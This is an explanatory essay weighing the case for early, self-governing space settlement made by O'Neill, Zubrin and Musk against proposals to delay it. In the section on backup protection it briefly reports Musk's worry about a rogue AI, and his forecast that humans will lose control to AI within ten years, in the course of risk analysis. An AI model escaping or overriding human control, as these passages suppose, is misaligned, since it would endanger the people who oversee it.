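# The Case for Early, Free Expansion into Space: O'Neill, Zubrin and Musk

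## Who argues for settling space early and freely, and what is the alternative?

Space settlement means permanent communities beyond Earth, where people live and raise families. So far astronauts have only made short visits or staffed research stations, and nobody has built a settlement. Since the 1970s a loose group of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs has argued that people should start settling space soon, and that those who go should run their own affairs. The best known are the physicist Gerard O'Neill, the engineer Robert Zubrin and Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX. The National Space Society, an American membership organization, campaigns for the same cause.

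O'Neill, Zubrin and Musk argue for early, free expansion into space. "Early" means people should begin as soon as the technology allows. "Free" means settlers should govern themselves instead of living under rules set by a world body or a distant government. "Expansion" means settlement should keep growing, with no planned stopping point.

A person can hold any of these views without the others. A government could settle Mars quickly but run it like a naval base, so the settlement would be early but not free. A person could also welcome towns on the Moon next decade and still think that no ship should leave for another star for a very long time, which is roughly the view of several critics discussed here.

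### The advocates

O'Neill (1927–1992) came to the subject from particle physics. According to the Space Studies Institute's page on *The High Frontier*, he joined Princeton in 1954 and two years later invented the storage ring, a technique for colliding particle beams. He was a finalist for the astronaut corps in 1967 but was not selected. According to Michaud's history of the pro-space movement, *Reaching for the High Frontier* (1986), O'Neill asked some of his freshman physics students in the fall of 1969 whether a planet's surface was the right place for a growing technological civilization. They calculated that a rotating pressure vessel in space could be up to several miles across. Journal editors rejected the idea for years as too far out, until *Physics Today* published it in September 1974. His book *The High Frontier* (1976) presented the idea to general readers.

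In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) proposed a free-space habitat, a very large rotating structure in orbit with Earth-like gravity inside. At full size it is a pair of cylinders, each 6.4 kilometers across and 32 kilometers long. People live on the inner surface, and the spin presses them against it. With a radius R of 3,200 meters and one turn every T = 114 seconds, the acceleration at the rim is 4π²R/T², or about 9.7 meters per second squared, close to gravity on Earth. O'Neill wanted to begin with a much smaller model for 10,000 people, later known as Island One. Of its 500,000 tons, 98% would come from the Moon, because moving a kilogram from there to the building site takes less than a twentieth of the energy needed to move it from Earth. He thought it could be ready by 1988, for about the price of the Apollo program.

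In his article, O'Neill treats self-government as a by-product of the engineering. A habitat that grows its own food and runs on its own sunlight needs little from anyone else, so he expected "small-scale governmental units, cultural diversity and a high degree of independence." A community of 200,000 people who wanted to keep their own language could stay apart. He listed this among the results of his study, but the supporting passage is three sentences long and comes in a part of the article that he introduced as speculation. He predicted what self-sufficient people would do, but did not argue there about whether anyone ought to let them.

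Zubrin became known for *The Case for Mars* (1996), which presented Mars Direct, a plan to send people to Mars cheaply by making the fuel for the trip home on Mars. The book led him to found the Mars Society. *The Case for Space* (2019) is much broader. Foust notes in his review that Mars gets one chapter among many, with topics that range from Earth orbit and the Moon to antimatter engines and magnetic sails for interstellar travel. Foust thought the "why" half of the book was weaker than the "how" half. For example, Zubrin wants surveyors, miners and demolition experts on the scene to deflect a dangerous asteroid, but specialists in planetary defense rarely if ever talk about sending a crew. Zubrin also argues more directly than any other advocate that a free society needs a frontier.

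Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to make life "multiplanetary," by which he means a civilization on more than one world, with at least one settlement able to survive without supplies from Earth. In November 2021 he connected this aim to the "great filter," in posts that Brown quoted in *SpaceX*. The economist Robin Hanson coined that term for whatever might stop civilizations from spreading among the stars, which would explain why we see no sign of any. Musk guesses that failing to settle a second planet is one such filter, and that a self-sustaining Mars "sets us up to become interstellar." The goal at that time was a city of a million people on Mars by 2050. In February 2026 he gave priority to a city on the Moon.

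The National Space Society formed in 1987, when the L5 Society merged with the better-funded but less lively National Space Institute, which the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had helped to start. Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small technology firm in Tucson, Arizona, founded the L5 Society in August 1975 after reading O'Neill's article. They named it after L5, a point 60 degrees behind the Moon in its orbit, where a habitat could keep a stable position. Keith Henson set the society the goal of disbanding at a mass meeting in a space colony.

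The society had 126 members that November and about 3,000 in 1978. Michaud found environmentalists, advocates of utopian communities and veterans of the protest movements among the early members, and one of their slogans was "decentralize — get off the planet." So the wish to get away from central authority was there from the start, often tied to the counter-culture. O'Neill kept his distance from the Hensons. The society's biggest political fight, in 1979, was against the Moon Agreement, a United Nations treaty on the use of the Moon.

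| | First destination | Who pays | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill | Habitats in high orbit, made from lunar and later asteroid material | Governments at first, then the habitats themselves | A modified habitat travels to a nearby star |
| Zubrin | Mars, with the Moon as a step on the way | A mix of government programs and private firms | Interstellar flight, perhaps by antimatter or magnetic sail |
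| Musk | Mars; since February 2026, the Moon first | A company, SpaceX, with NASA among its customers | Other stars, once a Mars city can sustain itself |

Who pays for a settlement affects how free it is, because sponsors tend to want a say. In *Space Colonies*, O'Neill (1976) hoped for a cooperative international program, with the colonists paying off the cost by building solar power satellites, which would beam energy down to Earth. In his 1974 article, he wanted Earth's support to end after the first two or three habitats, and estimated that by about 2000 a prospective colonist could save the family's fare from one or two years' salary. If that worked, the settlers would owe little to anyone. Musk's approach would leave them dependent on a company that builds their town and runs the only ships to it, which would give the company a strong hold over them.

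### The forecast O'Neill was answering

O'Neill's first readers had recently heard that growth would soon have to end. In 1970 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began using a computer model of the world to study population, farm output, industrial output, pollution and the depletion of non-renewable resources. They published the results for a general audience in 1972 as *The Limits to Growth*. In Michaud's summary, they found that the Earth could not support the then-current rates of economic and population growth much beyond 2100, if that long, and that people could live on it indefinitely only if they limited themselves and their production of goods. The oil crisis of 1973–74 greatly boosted the thesis.

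O'Neill himself cited the MIT group's work when he expressed hope for progress toward zero population growth. He did not attack the group's model but changed its boundary, because the results are different if people can use matter and sunlight from beyond the Earth.

O'Neill considered a worst case in which population kept growing at 1.98% a year, the average for 1965–71. At that rate, 3.9 billion people would become about 78 trillion, a 20,000-fold increase, in a little over 500 years. He estimated that the asteroid belt contains 4 × 10¹⁷ cubic meters of material and that one full-size habitat needs 1.4 × 10⁹ cubic meters, so the belt could supply nearly 290 million habitats. Each would house roughly 270,000 people, near the low end of the 200,000 to 20 million he thought a habitat could hold.

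The arithmetic is sound, but exponential growth would use up even a resource as large as the asteroid belt in five centuries. Expansion into space would therefore long delay the limit on growth without removing it, and O'Neill hoped that growth would slow well before anyone reached it.

His claim that emigration would relieve population pressure on Earth is harder to believe. In the same worst case, emigration cuts the Earth's population from a peak of 16.5 billion to 1.2 billion in under 30 years, which would require at least 1.4 million departures a day, before counting births. He did call the exercise an illustration, not a prediction.

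O'Neill also thought that settling space could solve five of the world's most serious problems, including poverty and pollution, "without recourse to repression." He linked growth to freedom because, if growth had to stop on a closed Earth, someone would have to enforce the limit, and he wanted a way to avoid that.

### What the law allows

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty would apply to a settler leaving today. Under Article II, space and celestial bodies are "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty," nor by use, occupation or any other means. No state can therefore claim part of Mars, however long its citizens have lived there. Under Article VI, each state is responsible for what its nationals, including companies, do in space, and private activities need a state's "authorization and continuing supervision." A SpaceX town on Mars would presumably stay under American supervision.

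Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no government may own land on a celestial body, but Article VI still requires a government to supervise the people who settle there. A free-space habitat avoids the question of land because it isn't on a celestial body, though under Article VIII the state that registers it keeps jurisdiction over the structure and any personnel aboard. Neither Article II nor Article VI provides for settlers who want to leave their parent state.

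Lawyers and governments also disagree about materials, which matters for O'Neill's plan because it depends on lunar soil. The United States holds that Article II covers natural resources only while they are "in place," and that Article I recognizes a right to exploit them. McGill University's *After Artemis II* reports that the United States repeated this position in April 2026. As for land, the Space Settlement Institute's *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City* (2026) finds no rule on private property in the treaty. The institute wants legislation that would let permanent settlements claim and resell the territory around their bases.

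### The proposal to wait

The best-known form of the opposing proposal is "the long reflection," which the philosopher Toby Ord described in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from destruction, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future is worth having, and only then start building it. The blog essay *For A Deep Reflection* explains that the order matters because the choices could determine the fate of conscious beings across a sextillion star systems and a trillion years. The philosopher William MacAskill has also promoted the idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes the long reflection as a stable state, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life. He now treats it as one version of a broader aim, which is to put society in a position to make good decisions about its future before it chooses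 a particular one.

MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought in August 2025, gives two reasons to consider delaying widespread settlement and mining. First, a country or company that reached the Solar System's resources before others could outgrow them all without fighting, since the Sun gives off about a billion times the energy that falls on the Earth. Second, almost all the resources people will ever use lie outside the Solar System, and the way the first arrivals divide them could last for a very long time. MacAskill would like new space laws to require international agreement for travel beyond the Solar System. He also favors laws that expire unless renewed, perhaps after 20 years, because nobody yet knows how people should use space resources.

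*Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, a Forethought list that MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse in March 2026, goes further. It includes a moratorium on interstellar travel until people can devise and enforce good government across space, or until a fixed date such as 2100. It also includes intense review of every payload going beyond orbit and an even division of the Solar System's resources among everyone alive, with a share held back for future generations. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these ideas only tentatively promising, and they are less confident that space governance matters now than they are about the other projects on the list. They raise it because they expect advanced AI to speed up industry enough to bring large-scale settlement much closer.

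A philosopher who signs as Caleb has set the argument out in premises, in a summary of *The Case Against The Stars* (2026). One ought not take a step now if all of the following hold:

- the step is effectively irreversible;
- it carries a non-negligible risk of something catastrophically bad;
- nobody can reliably prevent that outcome under present conditions;
- postponing the step keeps it available later and gives up no comparable benefit.

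Caleb thinks that founding "self-sufficient, autonomous colonies" and seeding distant planets with life both meet all four conditions. Caleb fears a catastrophe of suffering on an astronomical scale, from factory farming to entrenched tyranny over the colonists. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries instead that if enough independent actors spread through the galaxy, one of them will almost certainly create a danger that can eventually destroy them all.

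*Space governance*, by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, adds that if separate groups rush to settle space with relatively little governance, humanity-wide agreement becomes far harder to reach, including any agreement to stop and reflect. This objection applies to settling freely as much as to settling early, because the independence O'Neill looked forward to would make a hasty start difficult to correct.

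How much these critics disagree with the advocates depends a good deal on how far from Earth people would settle. MacAskill and Moorhouse's moratorium is on travel between stars. Caleb, answering a reader, did not rule out settlement within the Solar System, because people may be able to govern it more reliably. Musk's Mars city could perhaps go ahead on those terms, although he wants it to be "self-sufficient, autonomous" and sees it partly as a step toward the stars.

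Others would halt expansion much nearer Earth. The philosopher Ben Bramble would for now limit all new space activity to science run jointly by governments. Foust (2026), reviewing Bramble's book *Lunacy*, objects that this would probably rule out communications and navigation satellites too. Pultarova (2026) reports in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* that researchers called in November 2026 for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon, fearing irreversible damage to the lunar environment. A moratorium would block O'Neill's plan at its first step, a lunar mine.

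The advocates mostly dispute the last condition of Caleb's argument, that postponement gives up nothing comparable. Musk thinks postponement might give up everything, because he considers it "extremely uncertain how much time is left."

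## Why do the advocates say that settlement cannot wait?

Musk fears that the chance to settle space could disappear. O'Neill wanted to move quickly because he thought that a slow program would not pay for itself. He gave the figures in *Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth*, his July 1975 testimony to a subcommittee of the United States House of Representatives.

### O'Neill's business plan

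Work would start on the Moon, where a crew would dig up soil and feed it into a "mass driver," an electric motor in the form of a straight track several miles long. The track accelerates ten-pound buckets to lunar escape speed. Each bucket releases its load and returns on a side track, so nothing expensive leaves the Moon. A collector far out in space catches the soil, and workers use solar energy to turn it into metal, glass and oxygen. A crew of 2,000 would build Island One from these materials.

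The residents would earn their living by making solar power satellites. Other engineers had proposed launching such satellites from Earth, but O'Neill thought the economics were marginal because rockets would have to lift as much as half a million tons a year. A satellite made at the colony from lunar material would need very little from Earth.

Island One would take six years to build, and each later colony two. For the later colonies, O'Neill assumed that 4,000 colonists, twice the original crew, would work on the next habitat, and that practice would make them 1.5 times as productive. The other 6,000 would build two power satellites a year. This plan gives all 10,000 residents construction jobs, so it leaves out children, teachers and nurses, though O'Neill expected machines to do most of the support work. The colonies would double in number until there were 16, when the market for power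 would be saturated. He calculated that if construction began in 1982, the satellites could by 1995 supply all the new generating capacity the United States needed.

O'Neill warned that stretching out the program "would be disastrous." He estimated that Island One would cost $96 billion, and added $82 billion for carrying people and scarce elements to the later colonies. He assumed 10% interest and an electricity price of 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, falling to 1 cent. On those assumptions, the benefits were 2.7 times the costs. The ratio roughly doubled at 8% interest and fell to near 1.0, the break-even point, at 13%.

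Because of compound interest, a dollar of revenue that arrives ten years late is worth only 39 cents at a rate of 10%, so a ten-year gap between the spending and the sales would by itself reduce a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2.7 to about 1.0. This is a reason to move quickly once the money is spent, but a much weaker reason to start early, because postponing the whole program delays the costs along with the revenue. O'Neill examined a seven-year delay to develop better rockets and found that it would halve the total cost without much improving the ratio. He thought the delay unwise but worth further study. He wanted to start in the 1970s mainly so that oil-importing countries could escape the threat of a cutoff from the Middle East.

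The cost of Island One was also disputed. O'Neill estimated $33 billion in 1974. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center first estimated $200 billion, then $140 billion after it removed a launch system that the plan didn't need. O'Neill had assumed a pure oxygen atmosphere, no crew rotation and power plants a tenth as heavy for their output as NASA's. In his testimony he settled on $100 billion, give or take $50 billion, so the ratio of 2.7 is already based on about three times his original estimate. He reported favorable results for total program costs of up to $280 billion. NASA's highest estimate plus the $82 billion for later transport is $282 billion, almost exactly that limit.

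The plan did not persuade the federal government. When Senator William Proxmire was asked about federal money for it, he answered, "Not a penny for this nutty fantasy," as Simberg (2018) recounts in *The Return of the Space Visionaries*.

### What became of his assumptions

In 1974 O'Neill allowed $425 a pound, or about $940 per kilogram (roughly $5,600 in 2018 dollars), to carry freight from Earth to the building site. He expected to use freight rockets with engines developed for the Space Shuttle. Harry Jones of NASA estimated in 2018 that the Shuttle had cost about $54,500 per kilogram just to reach low orbit. SpaceX's share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), cites NASA figures of $18,500 for the historical average and $2,700 for the company's Falcon 9 rocket in 2010. Reaching low orbit did become cheap, about three decades after O'Neill needed it,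 though his figure was for a trip as far as the Moon's orbit.

The mass that must be launched is also a problem. Even with lunar material, Island One would have required 10,000 tons from Earth. By March 2026, all of SpaceX's Falcon launches together had put about 7,400 tons into orbit.

Nobody has built the first colony that O'Neill thought possible by 1988, or the full-size habitats he thought possible by 2008. The International Space Station weighs about 420 tons, while Island One was planned at 500,000 tons.

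Population growth has fallen far below O'Neill's worst case, as he hoped it would. It has slowed from 1.98% a year to about 0.85%. At that rate, the population would take nearly 1,200 years to grow 20,000-fold, instead of about 500. In 2024, the United Nations projected that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline. Crowding on Earth is therefore no longer much of a reason to hurry.

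Buyers for O'Neill's electricity have also become harder to find, since solar panels on the ground are now cheap. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, an essay on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, points out that Musk himself has argued for solar power on Earth over solar power from space because of cost.

### Musk's window and his backup

Musk's reasons for haste don't depend on selling anything. *Now Is the Time to Colonize Mars, Elon Musk Says* (Wall, 2015) reported on his talk to the American Geophysical Union that December. Musk said that people could now extend life to another planet for the first time. He hoped that this window would stay open for a long time, but said that it "may be open for a short time." He added that a self-sustaining outpost would be an insurance policy against disaster on Earth.

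The window argument and the backup argument are separate. The first is that the ability to settle space may not last, whatever a settlement is for. The second is that people should settle space to keep one catastrophe from ending humanity, but this does not by itself show that anyone must start this decade.

Musk draws his evidence for the window from history. In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, a 2017 paper in the journal *New Space*, he recalls that Americans reached the Moon in 1969, then had a Shuttle that could only reach low orbit, and then retired it. He argues that technology improves only when strong engineers work on it, and that past civilizations have lost abilities that people took millennia to recover.

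But the United States has recovered its ability to send crews to orbit. They have flown on SpaceX's Dragon capsule since 2020, and in 2025 the company launched Falcon 9 rockets 165 times. Musk's examples show that the window for settling space can close temporarily, but humanity would lose everything by delaying only if it closed permanently.

In the same paper he puts the threshold for a self-sustaining city at a million people, without deriving the number. An Apollo-style trip would cost about $10 billion per person. He wants to cut that to $200,000, about the median price of an American house at the time, and perhaps eventually to $100,000. Most of the saving would come from reusing the ships, and the rest from refueling in orbit, making fuel on Mars and choosing the right propellant. Moving a million people at 100 per ship would take 10,000 flights. Ships can leave only when the planets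 line up, about every 26 months, and he expects the job to take 20 to 50 of these launch windows, or 40 to 100 years from the first ship. He told his 2015 audience that he would probably not live to see the city sustain itself.

### The Moon first

The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* (2026) quotes a post from that February in which Musk put the Moon ahead of Mars. He wrote that SpaceX could build a "self-growing city" on the Moon in under ten years, while Mars would take more than 20. A ship can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, so engineers can correct their mistakes much faster than on Mars, which is six months away. He called "securing the future of civilization" the overriding priority and said work on a Mars city would begin in about five to seven years.

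The Moon was always closer than Mars, as The Space Review points out, and for years that had not swayed Musk. But his business had changed. SpaceX had just bought xAI, his artificial intelligence company, and planned to put AI data centers in orbit. Later it planned to build them in lunar factories and launch them into deep space with a mass driver. O'Neill's plan also used a mass driver, but its product was electricity rather than computing power.

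Zubrin called the change "a huge mistake," partly because the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city. Musk had made much the same argument in 2017, saying that the Moon is smaller than a planet, has no atmosphere and has fewer resources than Mars. If they are right, a lunar city could be built sooner than one on Mars, but it could help provide a backup only by speeding up the Martian city.

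*Musk reveals SpaceX's latest blueprint* (Wall Street observations, 2026) reports that, as of July, Musk planned to land on the Moon within three years and on Mars within five, and to send tens of thousands of people to the Moon within ten. His past timetables have been unreliable. Not long before, according to *Musk Embraces the Moon* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2026), he had planned to send five uncrewed ships to Mars in 2026 and the first crews in 2028.

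SpaceX makes the backup argument to investors in its prospectus. The company writes that living on one planet exposes humanity to threats it can neither predict nor control, and adds, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." It describes a lunar presence as a stepping stone to Mars. But it excludes transport to the Moon and Mars, and industry there, from its market estimate because their timing and scale are uncertain. In the first quarter of 2026, it put $7.7 billion of capital spending into AI and about $1.1 billion into its space business. The space business also spent $930 million on research and development for Starship, the rocket meant for Mars.

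Musk's pay is tied to Mars more directly. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted him a billion shares in 15 equal parts, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). To receive all of them, he must raise the company's market value to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. He must also still work for SpaceX at the time, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*. The company gives no date for the colony but hopes to fly uncrewed cargo as early as 2028. If the colony took 40 years from then, the low end of Musk's estimate, he would be in his late nineties. The shares would vest even if the colony depended on supplies from Earth, because the target is a number of people.

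### What a second world would protect against

A settlement protects nobody from a catastrophe on Earth until it can survive without supplies from Earth. If Earth collapsed while Mars still needed its medicines or computer chips, the settlers would eventually die too. On Musk's 2017 schedule, the protection would begin in the late 2060s at the earliest.

Natural disasters give little reason to hurry. The Practical Ethics essay puts the natural risk of extinction at not much more than one in a million per year. At that rate, waiting 50 years carries a risk of extinction of about one in 20,000. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is therefore a weak reason to settle another planet by 2050, though it is a fair reason to do so eventually.

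Human-made dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, are far more likely, so the case for urgency has to rest on them. But people can carry some of these dangers to Mars, or aim them at it. Musk has said that Mars might guard against a rogue AI. Maureen Dowd reported in *Vanity Fair* in 2017 that he made this point to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis answered that the AI would follow humans there. The Practical Ethics essay also treats a malevolent AI as unlikely to leave one world alone.

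Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026) quotes Musk's reply to a similar critic that July. Musk wrote that he had always known dangers from Earth would threaten Mars too, but that the difficulty of the journey helps. This is reasonable for a pandemic, since a six-month flight would act as a quarantine. The journey would give less protection against software, which can travel by radio, and the settlers would rely on robots and AI systems from the start. The reply is also hard to reconcile with his new plan, because the long trip and rare departures that would protect Mars are his reasons for going to the Moon first.

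In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview from the same month, Musk said he expects that humans will no longer be in control in ten years. He had said a Mars city would take more than 20. If he is right about both, the city will come too late to be a backup against AI, the danger he talks about most.

A second world would still reduce the risk from dangers confined to one planet, and survivors there could send help. Refuges on Earth could provide some of this protection at a small fraction of the cost, though they would be less isolated.

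### The case for waiting

Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, a biologist and a cartoonist, were enthusiasts when they began *A City on Mars* (2023) but became skeptics while writing it. Nobody knows whether people can conceive and raise healthy children in Martian gravity, nobody has kept a large group alive for years in a sealed ecosystem, and the law is unsettled. The Weinersmiths would spend the coming decades on these problems and then send a great many people at once, because a small settlement would lack the skills and numbers to survive if ships stopped coming. They also doubt the argument for Mars as a backup, since Earth after a nuclear war would still be easier to live on.

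An advocate can answer with Musk's point about engineers, which is that the ability to reach Mars may fade if nobody is flying there, and the big departure may never come. Under the Weinersmiths' plan, somebody must keep paying for rockets and research through decades without a settlement. But rocket building can continue under that plan, and satellite customers already pay for many rockets.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that someone who wants to maximize total welfare should rank safety far above speed in settling space. He estimates that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives, because the stars are burning energy that could support people. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute share of what is possible, while extinction loses all of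 it. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom allows that those who count only people already alive have more reason to hurry.

This refutes the idea that lost years are in themselves a reason for haste, but it doesn't refute Musk's position, because he recommends settlement as a safety measure. His dispute with Bostrom's reasoning is over whether effort spent on Mars lowers the risk of extinction more than the same effort spent on, say, preventing pandemics. The Practical Ethics essay leans toward working out what to do before acting. People will probably be richer and wiser later, but nobody knows when a disaster will strike, which is a reason to do some things early.

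### Pricing a fifty-year delay

How long to wait, as in the long reflection, depends on how fast the opportunity to settle space is disappearing and how much waiting improves the result. The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that each year there is a 0.5% chance that humanity permanently loses the ability to settle space. The chance of still having it after 50 years is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, so a 50-year wait carries about a 22% chance of losing it. Let p be the probability that a settlement succeeds if it begins now, and q the probability that it succeeds if it begins after the wait, assuming settlement is still possible. Waiting is better when 0.78 × q is greater than p, so q must be more than about 1.28 times p. If p is 50%, q must be above about 64%. If p is above 78%, no amount of preparation can justify a 50-year wait, because q cannot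 exceed 100%.

If the yearly risk is instead 0.1%, the same wait carries only a 5% risk of losing the opportunity, and it is justified if it makes success just 5% more likely. We can't tell from Musk's historical examples which figure is closer, because a lapse that ends after a century, or even a millennium, is not a permanent loss.

The calculation so far treats a failed expansion as no worse than staying home, but Caleb and other critics think it could be much worse. If a good expansion counts as +1, no expansion as 0 and a bad one as −0.5, with p still at 50%, waiting is better if it raises the chance of success to just 55%. If a bad expansion counts as −1, any improvement is enough. If it is worse than −1, humanity would do better never to expand than to start now at even odds.

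## Does a free society need a frontier?

Waiting to settle space would do more harm if people on Earth became less free in the meantime, as O'Neill and Zubrin both feared. O'Neill thought scarcity would give governments a reason to regulate everyone more tightly, while Zubrin thinks free societies decay once there is nowhere new to settle.

### O'Neill's small communities

O'Neill told Davis in a 1979 *Omni* interview, *Gerard K. O'Neill on Space Colonies*, that his motives were "largely humanistic." As he understood it, the Club of Rome, which had commissioned *The Limits to Growth*, had concluded that people and all their descendants would have to accept a more regulated life with fewer options. He reacted to this conclusion with "dismay and shock."

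O'Neill expected habitats of a few thousand to perhaps 50,000 people. Such a community would be self-sufficient, so it would have no reason to join a large state. Its government could be as simple as a New England town meeting, where voters gather to decide the town's business directly. It would also have less reason to fight. On Earth a country can gain land only by crossing a border, but people in a habitat could build another nearby. In 1974 he had been more cautious about this, conceding that the "maniacal wars of conquest" had not mainly been about territory.

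He thought the most important effect on Earth would come through imitation. People who saw small communities governing themselves in space would demand more local power at home. If they didn't get it, they would emigrate "and stop paying their earthly taxes." He cited the French Revolution as a precedent because he believed the American Revolution had largely set it off.

The town meeting suits only some of O'Neill's habitats. Boston replaced its town meeting with a city government in 1822, when it had fewer than 50,000 people, and O'Neill's full-size habitat would hold at least 200,000. The first habitats would be small enough for a town meeting, but they would depend on selling power to Earth. In January 1976 O'Neill told audiences in Washington that the first workforce in orbit would be hand-picked. He compared the place to an oil rig or a construction camp on the Alaska pipeline, where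 managers are in charge and workers who dislike the rules go home.

### Zubrin's argument from the frontier

Zubrin starts from a lecture on the American frontier that the historian Frederick Jackson Turner gave in Chicago in 1893. The political scientist Larry Arnhart summarizes the lecture in *Mars Isn't Turner's Frontier* (2024). The Census Bureau had just announced that the United States no longer had a clear line of western settlement. Turner argued that free land, and its steady retreat westward, explained how the country had developed. Settlers had to start again in primitive conditions, and the struggle made them practical, inventive and individualistic. This argument, known as the frontier thesis, left Americans wondering what would become of them without a frontier.

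Zubrin's *The Significance of the Martian Frontier* (1994) extends the thesis from America to all of Western humanist civilization, which he thinks will die without a new frontier. The National Space Society, which he once chaired, published the essay in its magazine.

Zubrin writes that medieval Europe had plenty of forest and wild land, but all of it belonged to somebody, and a ruling class had already decided who would fill each role. The Americas, he argues, had no established rulers. People who didn't fit in at home could prove their worth there, and their success undermined aristocracy even among those who stayed behind.

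Employers in the eastern United States were always short of workers because workers could go west. This shortage encouraged labor-saving machinery and better public schools. Zubrin expects labor to be even scarcer on Mars, so settlers would earn more than workers on Earth and invent more. They would be especially keen to develop fusion power, since the only major energy resource he could identify there is deuterium, a fusion fuel. People on Earth would see how well Martians lived and demand the same.

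Transport and communications are making cultures on Earth more alike, so Zubrin thinks only a society far from them could develop differently.

The last step in Zubrin's argument is that a frontier helps keep the peace. "Only in a universe of unlimited resources can all men be brothers," he writes. He argues that people who believe resources are fixed come to see every other nation as an enemy, which he expects to lead to tyranny, war and genocide. He thinks the belief is false, because people create resources by finding uses for things, but that most people will hold it anyway unless they can see unused resources in front of them.

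Zubrin therefore also argues that the chance to settle Mars may not last. He fears that a static society won't produce the inventive, independent people needed to do it, whereas Musk fears that people will lose the technology. In 1994 Zubrin thought the decline had already begun, citing the growth of regulation, the 95% re-election rate in Congress and slower technological progress.

#### Why it has to be Mars

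People could settle Antarctica or the seabed much more easily than space, but Zubrin rejects both because "the cops are too close." The Moon is farther away but has almost no hydrogen, nitrogen or carbon, which living things need. He thinks orbital habitats would be harder still to supply. O'Neill planned to bring those elements first from Earth and later from asteroids. Since Zubrin wrote, a NASA probe has found water ice near the Moon's south pole, so hydrogen is less scarce there than he supposed.

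Mars only partly meets his test of distance. A police force would need months to get there, but a radio message takes at most 22 minutes, whereas London's orders to colonial Virginia took weeks or months. Whoever runs the supply ships would still have power over the settlers.

### How the links hold up

The American frontier closed around 1890, and freedom did not decline over the next century. American women won the vote in 1920, Black southerners gained effective protection for their right to vote in 1965, and democracy took hold in Germany, Japan and South Korea. Zubrin wrote in 1994 that free societies had existed only during the four centuries of Western expansion, but by the 2021 edition of *The Case for Mars* he had added "aside from isolated pockets." He could reply that freedom decays slowly without a frontier, but a slow decay would be a weak reason to hurry into space.

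His evidence on technology is also dated. He called the innovations since 1963 insignificant compared with those of the previous 60 years, and listed technologies people should have had by 1994. Video calls are now ordinary and a maglev train runs in Shanghai, both achieved without a frontier, though nobody has built a commercial fusion reactor or a town on the Moon.

#### Too few would leave

America could affect wages and politics in Europe partly because so many Europeans could move there. About 50 million Europeans emigrated overseas between 1815 and 1930. Zubrin suggests that 100 immigrants a year would be enough to populate Mars. At that rate, even with births adding 3% a year, the settlement would have only about 61,000 people after a century. Musk's plan to move a million people in 40 to 100 years would average at most 25,000 a year, or about three in every million people alive.

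No employer or tax collector on Earth would notice such a loss. O'Neill's threat that people would leave and stop paying taxes would matter only if they emigrated on the enormous scale he imagined in 1974. Until then, Mars could influence Earth only by example, and only if Martian society were freer than societies on Earth.

#### Scarce labor can lead to slavery

The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that free land can make workers less free, contrary to what Zubrin expects. If anyone can take up a farm, landowners cannot hire help at a wage that leaves them a profit, so they have a motive to keep workers by force. Russia's landlords tightened serfdom while the country was gaining land, and planters in the American South used slaves. Domar concluded that the outcome depends on whether the government sides with the landowners. On Mars, an employer who had paid for a worker's passage and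 couldn't easily replace the worker would have a similar motive to prevent them from leaving.

#### What historians and economists found

Historians have criticized Turner heavily. Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, who would postpone space settlement, quote the historian William Cronon's 1987 verdict that repeated attacks "have left little of his argument intact." In Arnhart's summary, Cronon reports that critics fault Turner for using "frontier" so loosely that it could mean a line, a region, a kind of society or simply a lot of land. They also argue that the facts don't fit his thesis, since French Canada, the Spanish Southwest and South America had frontiers too, with very different results, and people in the American West were not much more likely to rise in the world than people in eastern cities.

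Native nations already lived on the land and had their own institutions, so Zubrin is wrong to describe the New World as a place without institutions. Governments took the land for settlers through war and through treaties, often made under pressure. *The Ecological Colonization of Space* (2011) recounts that Stewart Brand, a leading supporter of O'Neill, argued that "space colony" was a harmless term because there were no "Space natives" to colonize. He was right that settlers in orbit would dispossess nobody. But the history still weakens Zubrin's argument, because the American frontier depended on a strong central government that seized land and gave it away.

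Two studies by economists tested parts of the thesis. In "Frontier Culture," published in *Econometrica* in 2020, Samuel Bazzi, Martin Fiszbein and Mesay Gebresilasse tracked the frontier from 1790 to 1890 and counted how long each American county had spent on it. They defined a frontier county as one that was within 100 kilometers of the line of settlement and had fewer than six people per square mile. They used the share of children with uncommon first names as a sign of past individualism.

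Frontier counties had more such names. Residents of counties that spent longer on the frontier are still more individualistic today and more opposed to government redistribution. This is partly because individualists chose to go west, but the economists also found that living there made people more individualistic. The findings support Turner's view of the settlers' character, but they don't show that the frontier produced democracy, since people who dislike taxes can still deny others the vote.

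In "The Myth of the Frontier," Camilo García-Jimeno and James Robinson compared how much of each country's land in the Americas was still frontier in the mid-19th century with how democratic and prosperous the country later became. They found that the frontier's effect depended on the political institutions already in place. Where a small elite held power, it could hand the new land to its friends, and a large frontier did not make the country free. If the same holds on Mars, open land will tend to strengthen whatever system the first settlers start with, so who is in charge when they arrive matters most.

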